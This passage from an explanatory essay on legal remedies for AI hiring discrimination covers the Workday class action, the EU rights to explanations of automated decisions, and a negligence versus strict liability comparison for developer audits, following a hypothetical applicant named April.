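In June 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims under California law as well. She held that Workday would be directly liable for its own part in the hiring process, whether or not its customers are liable too (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Workday denies wrongdoing. It says that its technology looks only at qualifications and that it rigorously tests its products (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

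The latest dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to split them up, and also opposed wider classes that it says could include millions of people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

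That comparison is weaker than it sounds, since most job applications end in rejection or silence whoever reads them, so the test is whether the rates differ. Workday's point about scoring is more serious, but applicants can't see whether software scored them, so they depend on records that Workday and its customers hold. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

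If Workday loses, employers will still be liable. The agency theory adds the vendor's liability to theirs, so April could sue both the developer and Herbert's company.

### A right to an explanation

If April had applied for a job in the EU, she might have been able to demand an explanation before deciding whether to sue. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. It also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind them.

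A developer that only supplies a ranking may still be making an automated decision, even if it argues that the employer decides. The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in *SCHUFA* (2023), where a lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a low score. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning would probably cover April's ranking if Herbert nearly always follows it.

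In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her personal data had gone into the result and how. A complicated formula would not be enough. A company that says the information is a trade secret has to show it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

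The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation can miss discrimination if April's postcode and her college are each enough on their own to lower her score. A company could then truthfully report that changing only one of them would not have helped her.

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people the right to ask the deployer what part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affected them, and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even if a person made the final decision, so Herbert's company couldn't avoid it by having him click "approve". But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems have been postponed until December 2027, which probably delays the right for job applicants too.

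### What April could win

None of these rights to an explanation entitles April to money, though what she learns might help her sue. She could get compensation if she won, and she would not have to work out which of forty people made the mistake, because she would be suing the company.

The threat of such claims also gives developers a reason to take care. The system discussed earlier would wrongly reject 100 people a year without an audit and ten with one. Suppose each wrongful rejection costs the victim $100,000, every victim sues, and the law lets victims recover this loss.

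| Rule | Developer pays without an audit | Developer pays after a careful audit |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $9 million | $0 |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $1 million |

Under negligence, a developer that skips the audit pays for the 90 rejections the audit would have prevented. Auditing saves it $9 million under either rule, so strict liability adds nothing to the incentive to audit. Strict liability does affect what the developer does after the audit. If the audited system earns a profit of $600,000 a year, a developer liable only for negligence will keep selling it. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $400,000 a year, so it would have to find better tests, raise its prices or withdraw the system.

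This works only if victims sue. If one in ten does, strict liability costs the developer $100,000 a year after the audit, and the developer can keep selling the system at a profit. Most people in April's position never learn that software ranked them, so fewer than one in ten may sue.

Compensation also doesn't require anyone to have behaved badly. A company that loses under strict liability can pay April in full and still say, perhaps truthfully, that all its staff did their jobs properly. Many companies settle before judgment without admitting anything. A lawsuit may uncover an engineer who knew about the bias, and then April has someone to blame. If there was no such person, she can win her case and still have nobody to resent.
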